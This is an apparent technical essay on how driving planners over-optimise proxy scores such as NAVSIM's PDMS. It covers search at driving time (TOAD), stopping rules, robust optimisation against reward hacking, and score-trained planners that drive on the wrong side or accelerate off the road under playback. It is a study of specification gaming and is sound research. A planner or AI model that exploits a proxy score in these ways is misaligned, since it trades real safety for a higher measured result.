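Suppose the driving quality of candidate trajectories follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each candidate's score is its quality plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is then half its score, and error accounts for the other half on average.

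| Candidates | Expected score of the best | Expected quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 doubles the gap, which is an example of regressional Goodhart, but it also doubles quality. An engineer who took the score of 4.6 at face value would overestimate the chosen candidate's quality, but would still be right to compare 1,000 candidates instead of 10. More noise makes this improvement smaller but does not reverse it. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality, expected quality still rises from 0.5 with 10 candidates to 1.0 with 1,000.

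### When quality falls

Stronger selection can make the choice worse if a few errors are very large. Suppose one candidate in a thousand triggers a fault that gives it the maximum score regardless of its quality. With 10 candidates, the fault hardly matters, and the expected quality of the choice is still 1.1. Expected quality rises to 1.6 with 100 candidates, then falls to 0.8 with 1,000, because the chance of including at least one faulty candidate is now 63%. With 10,000 candidates, the planner almost always picks a faulty one, so its choice is no better than a random draw. Heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often than normally distributed errors do, can have a similar effect.

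In this example the choice never becomes worse than random, because the faults are unrelated to quality. An omitted quantity can do more damage if the planner can trade it for a higher score. Suppose a car passes a parked van at v metres per second. The score gives v points for the time saved but omits the danger to anyone who steps out, which should subtract v²/16 points. The true value is therefore v − v²/16. A planner that can choose speeds up to 6 m/s picks the fastest, for a score of 6 and a true value of 3.75. If it can choose speeds up to 12 m/s, its score doubles but the true value drops to 3. The true value is highest at 8 m/s and negative above 16 m/s.

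A search can also move beyond the trajectories for which score and quality agreed. Drawing more candidates from a fixed distribution only makes rare ones more likely to appear, but generating new candidates near the previous highest-scoring ones shifts the distribution. After several rounds, the search may be scoring trajectories unlike any that the designer checked or that were in the scorer's training data.

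### A geometric account

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how a search can raise both proxy and true reward for a while and then raise only the proxy. The paper covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, and describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less than earlier ones. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected return.

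A policy's frequencies can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and all achievable points form a convex shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy is the one whose point lies farthest in that direction. Two reward functions rank all policies identically only if the angle between them is zero after removing the parts of each that contribute the same amount under every policy.

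An optimiser that always takes the steepest route starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises as well. When the path reaches the boundary of the shape, it has to turn and follow a face. Moving along that face still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

A two-dimensional example shows the turn. Suppose a policy's quality is p + c, where p is progress and c is the room it leaves for others. The proxy is 3p + c, which gives progress too much weight, so the directions in which quality and the proxy increase fastest are 27 degrees apart. Neither p nor c can be negative, c can't exceed 4, and traffic limits 2p + c to at most 10.

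| Point on the path | Progress | Room | Proxy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Traffic limit reached | 4 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Highest proxy | 5 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

Up to the traffic limit, the planner makes more progress and also leaves more room. Beyond that limit, each extra unit of progress reduces room by two units, which raises the proxy score but lowers driving quality. The last one-point gain in the proxy score reduces quality by one point.

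Reaching a boundary doesn't always make the true reward fall. If the limit had been p ≤ 4, the path would have turned towards more room, and both numbers would have kept rising. But Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent the proxy gains less per unit of movement after each turn. The path therefore points further from the proxy's own direction with each turn, so the true reward is more likely to fall as optimisation continues. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes a fall less likely.

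To measure how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small problems, including grid mazes, walks beside a cliff, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. This figure includes falls of any size and depends on how they sampled the problems, so it is not an estimate of how often driving planners over-optimise. The experiments do show that the effect can occur without a contrived reward, although most of these imperfect proxies caused no fall.

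The geometry doesn't transfer directly to NAVSIM's score, PDMS. It applies when the return is a sum of rewards for individual steps, but the gates in PDMS depend on the whole trajectory. A planner that searches over single trajectories also isn't moving through the space of policies. A driving search can still reach a similar boundary once it has used up the changes that improve both the score and the driving.

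### Wrong formulas and wrong estimates

When a planner uses a learned scorer, two errors separate the predicted score from driving quality. The formula that the scorer learned to predict may be wrong, or the scorer may predict the formula badly. In symbols,

predicted score − quality = (predicted score − formula) + (formula − quality).

Engineers can measure the first bracket by applying the official formula to the chosen trajectory. If the predicted score rises while the official score falls, the search is selecting trajectories that the scorer overrates. If the official score rises while the car drives more often on the wrong side of the road, the formula itself is flawed.

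The two errors need different remedies. Training the scorer on more varied trajectories can reduce its prediction error, but it can't add a term that the formula lacks. It may even make the driving worse, because a perfect scorer for PDMS would always rank squeezing past the parked van above moving out. An inaccurate scorer might sometimes rank moving out higher, and the car would then leave more room.

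### How TOAD searches

Planners that choose from a set of proposals normally use their scorer once, to rank the set. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) also use the scorer to guide a further search. Their method, TOAD, can be added to any planner that outputs trajectories. It changes the search without retraining the networks, so it is an unusually direct test of stronger optimisation.

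TOAD starts by converting the base planner's selected trajectory into controls, namely an acceleration and a turning rate for each of eight steps. A simple model of a car's motion converts controls back into positions. Searching over controls keeps every sample smooth and physically feasible, whereas randomly changing the positions would produce jagged paths.

The search uses the cross-entropy method. In each round, TOAD draws 64 sets of controls from a normal distribution centred on the current best guess, scores the resulting trajectories and keeps the top eight. The mean and spread of those eight define the distribution for the next round. TOAD normally runs five rounds, or 100 if the base planner chooses from a fixed set of more than 8,000 trajectories.

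In each round TOAD maximises

J = S − 0.5 · ‖u − u₀‖² − 0.05 · C,

where S is the score predicted by the learned scorer, u the controls under consideration and u₀ the controls of the base planner's choice. The middle term is an anchor, which penalises moving away from that choice. C adds up the squared amounts by which acceleration, jerk and turning exceed standard comfort limits.

The anchor and the initial spread of the samples keep the search in a trust region, where Xu and colleagues expect the scorer to be reliable. TOAD sets the initial spread to half the spread of the base planner's proposals, with a small minimum, so it explores more widely when those proposals differ more.

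After the last round, TOAD compares the mean of the final distribution with the original trajectory. It returns whichever has the higher predicted score after the comfort penalty, and leaves the anchor out of this comparison. The returned trajectory can't be worse than the original by this predicted measure, but it can be worse by the official score.

### Scores close to the human driver's

Xu and colleagues added TOAD to seven planners, using the scorer from Kirby and colleagues' DrivoR each time. Every planner's average NAVSIM score rose. The table shows results on the first version of the benchmark for the strongest planner, the weakest planner and the human driver.

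| | Collisions (NC) | Drivable area (DAC) | TTC | Progress (EP) | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 99.1 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 99.0 | 99.3 | 96.8 | 91.8 | 94.7 |
| ZTRS | 98.8 | 99.5 | 95.1 | 74.7 | 86.9 |
| ZTRS with TOAD | 98.4 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 82.1 | 89.0 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

DrivoR with TOAD scores within 0.1 points of the human drivers, and its mean over five random seeds equals their score of 94.8. But the human drivers had no collisions that counted against them, while the planner's collision score of 99.0 means that it was at fault in roughly 120 of the 12,146 scenes, or more if some of the collisions were with static objects, which lose only half the score. The planner makes up for these scenes by progressing faster in the others.

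The same exchange occurs within a single planner, ZTRS. Search raised its progress score by 7.4 points and its total by 2.1, while all three safety measures declined. The drop in the drivable-area score alone corresponds to about 110 more scenes in which the car left the road. This is an improvement by PDMS because of how the formula weighs progress against safety, so better predictions would not prevent it.

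Other planners improved in both safety and progress. With DiffusionDrive, for example, the collision score rose from 98.2 to 99.0, drivable area from 96.2 to 98.7 and progress from 82.2 to 87.0. On the harder scenes of NAVSIM's second version, search mostly improved safety but reduced progress. For a planner called iPad, the collision score in the benchmark's second stage rose from 83.6 to 93.0 while progress fell from 85.4 to 78.4, and the total EPDMS rose from 34.7 to 49.8.

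Averages also hide losses in individual scenes. Xu and colleagues found that, across three planners, TOAD lowered the score in 18 to 28% of scenes on the first version and 21 to 35% on the second. Most of these losses were small reductions in progress. Drops of more than 10 points occurred in 2 to 4% of scenes on the first version and 5 to 17% on the second, mostly in narrow corridors, close following, crossing traffic and dense, slow traffic.

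### Scorers that fail away from their training set

Xu and colleagues then repeated the search with other scorers. GTRS-A was trained only to rate a fixed vocabulary of precomputed trajectories. DrivoR's scorer was trained together with a trajectory generator to rate whatever the generator produced. The table gives EPDMS on NAVSIM's second version. Re-ranking means the scorer only chooses among the planner's existing proposals.

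| Planner | Unchanged | Re-ranked by GTRS-A | Search with GTRS-A | Re-ranked by DrivoR | Search with DrivoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 34.7 | 34.5 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 49.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 40.9 | 40.3 | 38.1 | 37.3 | 49.7 |
| DrivoR | 54.6 | 38.2 | 24.7 | – | 56.3 |

Hydra-MDP is the most informative case because it uses the same vocabulary as GTRS-A. The result stayed almost the same when GTRS-A chose among trajectories it had trained on, but the official score fell when the search moved away from them. A developer who tested the scorer only by re-ranking Hydra-MDP's proposals would have missed the problem. For DrivoR, re-ranking alone caused a large drop, probably because DrivoR generates its own proposals, which GTRS-A had not been trained on.

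These falls come from bad predictions rather than a bad formula, since the official score itself declined. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the scorers were trained. This is plausible, but the scorers also differ in other ways, and no experiment changed only the training trajectories.

Search can do better than re-ranking, even with a poor scorer and even though it is the more powerful optimiser. With SparseDriveV2, another fixed-vocabulary scorer, re-ranking lowered Hydra-MDP's score to 9.5, but search lowered it only to 29.6. This is probably because the anchor kept the search close to the planner's own choice, while re-ranking could pick any proposal. With DrivoR's better scorer, re-ranking lowered Hydra-MDP's score by 3.6 points, while search raised it by 8.8.

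### Longer searches

To choose a search length, Xu and colleagues varied the number of rounds for iPad on a separate set of scenes that partly overlaps the test set. Official EPDMS peaked after five rounds and then declined, although the objective still guided every later round. Drawing more candidates in each round generally helped. A better optimiser also helped. On DrivoR, the cross-entropy method gained 1.7 points, while ten steps of gradient ascent on the same objective gained 0.5. The longer searches therefore did not do worse simply because the optimisation was stronger.

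Xu and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the learned scorer and EPDMS don't fully agree. They give the example of extended comfort, which the scorer doesn't model. The scorer's mistakes on the terms it does model could also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

The anchor made a larger difference than the comfort penalty. In the same experiments, the full method scored 48.5 with iPad. The score fell to 46.9 without the comfort penalty, 44.4 without the anchor and 35.7 without the learned score. Removing the anchor lowered DrivoR's result by 4.5 points, more than the 1.7 points TOAD gained on the test scenes. This suggests that DrivoR would have done worse with an unanchored search than with no search.

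### What the search traded away

Zhu and colleagues later examined how the components of the score changed during TOAD's search on DrivoR. They used the released software, which runs ten rounds on the first version of the benchmark. In each scene, they followed the trajectory TOAD would deploy and the candidate with the highest predicted PDMS so far. The second shows what the search would select without the anchor and the comfort penalty.

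On a set of difficult scenes, one round of search raised the official PDMS of the highest-scoring candidate by 0.8 points. Its compliance with driving direction, which PDMS does not count, fell from 94 to 91, and its EPDMS fell from 80.9 to 79.5. Later rounds changed little. Since the official PDMS did rise, prediction error can't explain the loss of compliance.

The deployed trajectory lost less direction compliance, scoring 93.1 after ten rounds compared with 90.6 for the highest-scoring candidate. On NAVSIM's standard test scenes, deploying TOAD changed PDMS from 94.8 to 94.9, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. EPDMS fell from 89.3 to 89.0 and lane keeping from 84.9 to 84.0. The planned heading became steadier, with total jitter down from 0.39 to 0.25 radians, although neither PDMS nor EPDMS rewards this directly.

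The released version for NAVSIM's second benchmark includes driving direction in its objective. With this version, search raised direction compliance slightly, from 99.3 to 99.4 on the original scenes and from 93.7 to 93.9 on the artificial ones. This is consistent with the earlier decline being caused by leaving direction out of the objective. However, the two versions also use different trained networks and different weights for the other terms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including direction.

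Zhu and colleagues also tested TOAD over four seconds of driving, replanning every half second, in 288 scenes selected because another planner had failed in similar situations. Search raised PDMS from 84.3 to 91.6 when a simulated controller followed the plans, and from 76.1 to 85.4 when the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. Some planners trained by reinforcement learning improved in only one of these settings. In an earlier run where the car moved exactly as planned, it left the drivable area in 19 scenes with TOAD, down from 41. Direction compliance stayed at about 99 or above.

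Xu and colleagues had similar results in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that TOAD's settings were not tuned for. DrivoR's driving score rose on scenes from three of four datasets, most clearly on one where it went from 39.7 to 49.9. It fell from 44.2 to 42.8 on the fourth, where the car completed less of its route. The search therefore improved much of what these simulators measure but slightly worsened a quantity that its objective did not include.

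### Anchoring

An anchor is useful because a scorer's errors are usually larger for unfamiliar trajectories. In the earlier selection example, every candidate had the same amount of noise, so halving all the scores corrected the planner's estimates of quality without changing its choice. Now suppose that quality has a variance of 1, and that a familiar trajectory scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 while an unfamiliar one scores 3 with an error variance of 1. The expected quality is 2.5/1.25 = 2.0 for the familiar trajectory and 3/2 = 1.5 for the unfamiliar one, so a planner that allows for the noise picks the familiar trajectory despite its lower score.

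TOAD's anchor does this only roughly, using distance from the base planner's choice as a stand-in for unfamiliarity. As written, the formula adds squared accelerations in m/s² to squared turning rates in radians per second. At 14 m/s, changing the turning rate by 0.1 radians per second changes lateral acceleration by 1.4 m/s² but adds only 0.01 to the squared distance. A 1.4 m/s² change in forward acceleration adds 1.96. The anchor therefore penalises changes in braking and accelerating far more than changes in steering.

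The main drawback of an anchor is that it depends on the base planner. If the base planner fails to propose braking for a pedestrian, the anchor penalises plans that brake, and a strong enough anchor prevents the search from choosing one. A weak anchor gives the search more freedom to exploit errors in the scorer. An anchor also limits damage from a flawed formula only to the extent that the base planner already drives well in ways the formula omits.

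For weaker scorers, Xu and colleagues tested two further safeguards. The search ends when the scorer's confidence in the best samples falls below 80% of its initial value, and TOAD accepts the new trajectory only if the base planner's own scorer also rates it higher. These rules raised DrivoR's score from 24.7 to 54.2 with GTRS-A and from 40.1 to 54.8 with SparseDriveV2. DrivoR scores 54.6 without search, so the safeguards prevented the harm but left almost no benefit.

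### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that guarantees true reward will not fall. The rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimiser tracks how much proxy reward it gains per unit of change in the policy's action frequencies, and stops when this rate drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector.

In the example with progress and room, the proxy gains 3.2 per unit of movement before the traffic limit and 0.45 after it. With the correct bound of 27 degrees, the threshold is 1.4, so the optimiser stops at the limit, where quality is 6. If the designer knew the proxy was within 5 degrees of the true reward, the threshold would be 0.28 and the optimiser could safely continue, because any true reward that close to the proxy would still be rising.

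The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. It has to stop optimisation as soon as any true reward within the bound might decrease, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In four out of five experiments, ordinary optimisation would not have caused a fall, so stopping early could only lose reward. If the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as without the rule.

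Estimating that angle for a driving cost would require independent judgements of driving quality, such as expert ratings. Working out how often a planner takes each action in each situation would also take a lot of resources. TOAD's limit of five rounds is a simpler kind of early stopping, which its developers set by checking official EPDMS on held-out scenes. This protects against over-optimising the learned scorer but not against flaws in EPDMS, because the developers used EPDMS to choose when to stop.

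### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Another approach is to optimise for many possible true rewards at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the true reward has a known correlation with the proxy in the situations that a reference policy encounters, but may differ from it in any way elsewhere. The method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with this assumption.

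They solve for that worst reward exactly. If the new policy never goes anywhere the reference policy doesn't, its improvement in true reward over the reference is at least

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²),

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. G is the improvement in proxy reward, in its own standard deviations. The divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference. A policy that confines itself to half of what the reference does, and does it twice as often, has a χ² of 1.

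Suppose r is 0.5 and the new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. With a χ² of 1.2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.11. With a χ² of 2, the bound is −0.37, so the policy might be worse than the reference even though its proxy reward is the same as in the first case. A better proxy allows the policy to move further safely. If r were 0.9, a χ² of 2 would still guarantee an improvement of 0.46.

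Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering game and the training of language models, but not on trajectory planning. It achieved better worst-case returns than ORPO, an earlier method that regularises towards a reference policy, and was competitive on the true reward. The first result is unsurprising because the method optimises the worst case. Liu and colleagues also excluded trajectories in which a policy entered situations that the reference policy never visited, and reported separately how often this happened. In those situations, the worst possible reward has no lower limit.

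The method depends heavily on r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. A high correlation in ordinary driving would also be weak evidence about rare cases. A score could agree with driving quality in nearly all recorded traffic and still rank the wrong way of passing a parked van first.

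It is also hard to estimate how far a policy departs from the reference. ORPO trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and ORPO policies kept visiting unfamiliar situations partly because that network was trained too little. The theoretical error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, which resembles many planning costs. This assumption rules out implausible worst cases and shows the designer which features a policy is most vulnerable to. The version's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from the list. If the list contained only PDMS's terms, clearance would be missing, so a planner using this version would still squeeze past the parked van. The general version could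 favour moving out if the reference drivers usually do, since squeezing past would then depart from their behaviour.

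## What changes when planners are trained on a driving score

Unlike a search at driving time, training on a driving score changes the planner's networks, so anything the score leaves out can affect how the planner drives in every scene.

Developers usually train a planner with imitation learning first and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the planner proposes several trajectories for the same scene, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward is often a rule-based benchmark score such as PDMS. Yang and colleagues caution that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change looks natural or a car yields at the right moment.

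Zhu and colleagues studied planners whose developers had released one version trained by imitation and another trained further on a score. They compared the two versions on the score and on aspects of driving that the score measures poorly or not at all.

### Four stages between a plan and its score

A planner outputs a list of future positions, and four stages turn this list into a score. In the execution stage, a simulated controller follows the plan, which gives the motion the car would actually make. In the measurement stage, software computes quantities such as peak jerk from that motion. Each quantity then becomes a subscore between 0 and 1, often by comparison with a threshold, and aggregation combines the subscores into one number. In symbols, the score of a plan u is

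S = G(h(m(T(u)))),

where T is execution, m measurement, h the subscores and G aggregation.

A difference between two plans affects the score only if it survives all four stages. For a measured behaviour D with subscore c = h(D), the chain rule gives

∂S/∂D = ∂G/∂c · h′(D).

The score provides no gradient for a behaviour that its formula leaves out (∂G/∂c = 0) or that is on the passing side of a threshold (h′(D) = 0). The controller can also remove differences between plans before they are scored, for example by driving a jagged plan and a smooth one in nearly the same way.

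Zhu and colleagues tested each of these possibilities in two ways. They edited plans in a way that should barely change the score, and checked whether it changed. They also checked whether the same behaviour had become worse in trained planners with higher scores. The second test is needed because a behaviour that the score ignores can get worse, but won't necessarily do so.

### Before and after training

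The table shows results on NAVSIM's standard test scenes, with the imitation-trained version before the reinforcement-learning version. ReCogDrive comes in two sizes, 2B and 8B. EPDMS is another score for the same plans. Heading jitter adds up how unevenly the planned direction changes from one half-second to the next, so it is zero for a straight line or a steady bend.

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
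|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 84.2 → 85.9 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 98.7 → 98.5\* | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 85.2 → 85.5\* | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 71.5 → 81.2 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

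\* Not a statistically supported change.

PDMS rose for every planner. All except NoRD became worse at keeping to their lanes and planned less steady paths, and the two ReCogDrive planners and DiffusionDrive also became worse at following the direction of traffic. Their gains shrink under EPDMS, which counts direction and lane keeping. DiffusionDrive's gain falls from 2.9 points to 0.3.

ReCogDrive and NoRD trained on PDMS itself, while Qwen-Drive's reward used slightly different weights and an extra term for staying close to the recorded drive, which may be why its direction and jitter changed so little. The DiffusionDrive comparison compares two releases of the software, so training on a score may not be the only difference between them.

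The added measures are also proxies for driving quality. Some of the decline in lane keeping may be harmless or even welcome, such as when the car moves out to pass a parked van. Jitter is measured in the plan, which may differ from the ride. The table shows that a higher score came with changes most people would not want, but because nobody rated the driving, it cannot show whether the driving became worse overall.

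### Driving on the wrong side

PDMS gives driving direction no weight, but another term might still penalise wrong-way driving indirectly. To check, Zhu and colleagues took a trajectory along the centre of the route and shifted it sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m without changing its speed. They kept pairs in which one version drove against traffic but both passed the collision and drivable-area gates, had the same time-to-collision and comfort scores, and differed in progress by no more than 10 cm.

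This left 42 pairs from 37 difficult scenes. The wrong-way trajectories covered an average of 8.8 m against the direction of traffic, yet the mean difference in PDMS was 0.002 points out of 100. If driving direction had been a gate, as it is in EPDMS, the mean difference would have been about 80 points.

By construction, these pairs exclude cases in which an oncoming car was close enough to affect time-to-collision or cause a crash, so they represent a car on the wrong side of an apparently empty road. A separate direction term matters most in this situation, because another vehicle may be about to come round a bend.

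For ReCogDrive 2B, direction compliance fell by 1.3 points after training. That equals about 160 more scenes with violations out of 12,146 if every new violation scored zero, and more if some received half marks. This is a small share of the test, but driving into oncoming traffic is a serious fault.

### Comfort below the threshold

Across 24 planner configurations, plans failed NAVSIM's comfort term in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). Because nearly every plan passes, the term has almost no influence on training.

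One of the six checks in NAVSIM's comfort score is meant to limit lateral acceleration, but it always passes because the motion model always outputs a lateral acceleration of zero. In a steady bend, only the turning-rate limit of 0.95 radians per second still constrains cornering. At 14 m/s, this allows a lateral acceleration of 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide and well above the intended limit of 4.89 m/s².

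Thresholds also produce ties. DiffusionDrive's second version chooses from 800 candidate trajectories per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates shared the highest PDMS, and a typical tie included about 147 of them. The tied candidates' planned peak lateral accelerations ranged from 1.0 to 6.3 m/s², and their heading jitter ranged from 0.4 to 7.3 radians.

Zhu and colleagues used nuPlan and a planner called Plan-R1 to test whether training changes motion within the passing range. Training raised the planner's closed-loop score from 85.5 to 88.9 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and from 81.0 to 87.7 when they reacted. Its average peak jerk along the direction of travel also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ with recorded traffic and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ with reactive traffic. The comfort term showed no clear change with recorded traffic and fell by less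 than one point with reactive traffic.

The threshold hides this slight increase in Plan-R1's jerk, but passengers may not mind it. A jerk of 1 m/s³ is gentle, and participants in de Winkel and colleagues' simulator experiment did not, on average, find higher jerk less comfortable. After training, Plan-R1 also left the road less often, obeyed speed limits more closely and planned steadier paths.

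Replacing the threshold with a comfort score that falls gradually as motion gets harsher helps little if the controller has already removed the harshness before the measurement. Zhu and colleagues rescored DiffusionDrive's existing plans with three such scores. The second release still outscored the first under all of them, and under the strictest it kept 65% of its lead on difficult scenes.

### A controller that smooths the plan

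NAVSIM follows the planner's waypoints with a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that balances staying close to the plan against avoiding abrupt control inputs. The regulator drives a bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front and one rear wheel. NAVSIM scores this simulated car's motion, not the waypoints themselves.

The controller changes a human driver's trajectory little. The recorded positions imply a typical peak acceleration of 0.37 m/s², and the simulated car reaches 0.32 m/s². After reinforcement learning, the peak implied by Qwen-Drive's plans rose from 0.67 to 1.65 m/s², but the simulated car reaches only 0.28 m/s². Similarly, the peak acceleration or braking in ReCogDrive 2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the executed peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

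Editing the plans confirms that smoothing them barely changes the score. Zhu and colleagues replaced each waypoint from DiffusionDrive's second version, apart from the first and last, with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This moved waypoints by about 40 cm on average and removed 70% of the heading jitter in difficult scenes, but PDMS changed by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. They also evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans without changing the path. The largest rate of change in speed fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and PDMS fell by 0.02 points.

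A jagged plan isn't necessarily a fault, because passengers feel the executed motion and smoothing the plan is part of a controller's job. Zhu and colleagues likewise say that a benchmark hasn't failed just because tracking makes the planner and controller work well together. But training on the score provides little incentive to remove the jaggedness, which may have a different effect with another controller.

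### When successive plans disagree

On the original scenes of NAVSIM's second version, training lowered extended comfort, which compares successive plans, from 76 to 33 for ReCogDrive 2B, from 77 to 20 for ReCogDrive 8B and from 81 to 34 for Qwen-Drive. The overall scores of these three planners did not clearly change, although the planners had gained 6 to 8 points of EPDMS on the same scenes when Zhu and colleagues rescored single plans made from recorded images. NoRD's extended comfort rose from 60 to 65, and its overall score rose from 17.8 to 25.7.

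Inconsistent plans were one reason the gains disappeared. Another may have been that the trained planners handled artificially rendered camera views less well, which the full test uses even for the original scenes.

### The same planners with a different execution method

Zhu and colleagues also ran these planners in the 288 closed-loop scenes they used for TOAD, once with NAVSIM's controller and once with a method they call playback. Under playback, the simulator moves the car exactly to its planned position half a second ahead, at the planned speed, and the planner then replans. Traffic, rendering and scoring were the same in both runs. The table shows the average PDMS before and after reinforcement learning.

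| Planner | With the controller | Change | With playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | +21.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | +15.8 | 69.0 → 49.0 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | +13.6 | 78.7 → 39.8 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | +18.6 | 51.6 → 67.2 | +15.6 |

Training on a driving score helped all four planners when the controller executed their plans, but made three of them much worse with playback. Qwen-Drive's imitation version left the road in 66 scenes with the controller and 26 with playback. The version trained on the score left the road in 27 scenes with the controller and 111 with playback.

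One possible explanation is that training adapted the plans to the controller. Training rewarded each plan for the simulated motion it produced, so odd-looking waypoints could score highly if the controller tracked them well. Zhu and colleagues also say the controller may suppress variations that do harm under playback, but they did not identify which ones or claim that training selected for them.

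The large difference appeared only when the planner had to respond repeatedly to the results of its earlier plans. The first plan in each scene was identical under both methods. When Zhu and colleagues executed Qwen-Drive's first plan without replanning, switching from the controller to playback lowered the trained version's score by only 0.5 points. Rendered images alone are unlikely to explain the reversal, because replacing recorded images with rendered ones in the original scenes lowered both versions' scores by similar amounts, 7.9 points for imitation and 7.1 for reinforcement learning.

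### Speeding up at every replan

Qwen-Drive's plans show how a car can accelerate off the road even when most of its plans involve slowing down. Under playback, the change in the car's speed from one step to the next is the change already in the previous plan plus a revision. The revision is the difference between the new and old plans' speeds for the same moment.

Suppose a plan has the car travelling at 8 m/s in half a second and slowing to 7.5 m/s half a second later. The car reaches 8 m/s and replans. If the new plan raises the next speed from 7.5 to 9.7 m/s, a revision of +2.2 m/s, the car speeds up by 1.7 m/s instead of slowing down. If this happens at seven replans in a row, the car gains about 12 m/s in three and a half seconds.

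In an earlier set of 287 playback drives, 83% of the trained planner's plans predicted slowing between half a second and one second ahead. But its revisions raised the speed by an average of 2.2 m/s, while the imitation version's lowered it by an average of 0.3 m/s. All seven revisions increased the speed in 196 scenes with the trained planner, compared with one scene with the imitation version.

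In one example, the planner trained on the driving score approached a junction at 4.9 m/s, reached 17.1 m/s and left the road after four seconds. The imitation version first stopped, then took about 12 seconds to cover roughly the same distance and stayed on the road. Zhu and colleagues took this scene from a group in which the score-trained planner had scored zero, so it doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

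With the controller, the average revision fell to +0.6 m/s. Playback may amplify the problem because it calculates the car's new speed from only a tenth of a second of the planned path, so one uneven gap between positions can give the next plan a misleading starting speed. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhu and colleagues measured speed over half a second instead, the trained planner's average revision fell only to +1.0 m/s, compared with −0.2 m/s for the imitation version.

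ReCogDrive failed in another way, with some plans moving the car forward for half a second and then backward. Under playback, the number of plans that moved the car back by more than half a metre rose from 13 to 528 out of 2,288 for the smaller model, and from 1 to 646 for the larger one.

Playback is less realistic than using the controller, because no real car can jump to a planned position and speed. The controller results are therefore the better guide to a car with a similar controller, and they favour the trained planners. But a real car will have different tyres, delays and control software, and these experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain. All the scenes were simulated, lasted four seconds and came from a set chosen for difficulty. Traffic in the main comparison did not react. In separate playback runs with reactive traffic, Qwen-Drive's score still fell after training,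 from 76.6 to 40.8, but there was no matching run with the controller.

### Why NoRD improved

NoRD's PDMS rose more than any other planner's in the comparison, and its direction compliance, lane keeping and jitter also improved. It kept its gains in playback and on the full version of NAVSIM's second benchmark. In the main comparison, every measure clearly improved except how closely the simulated car followed the plan.

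In *NoRD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) deliberately started with a weak planner. They trained it to imitate only 80,000 recorded examples, without the written explanations of driving decisions that many similar models learn from, and left most of the learning to the reinforcement stage. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), raised PDMS only from 76.7 to 77.2, while a variant called Dr. GRPO raised it to 85.6.

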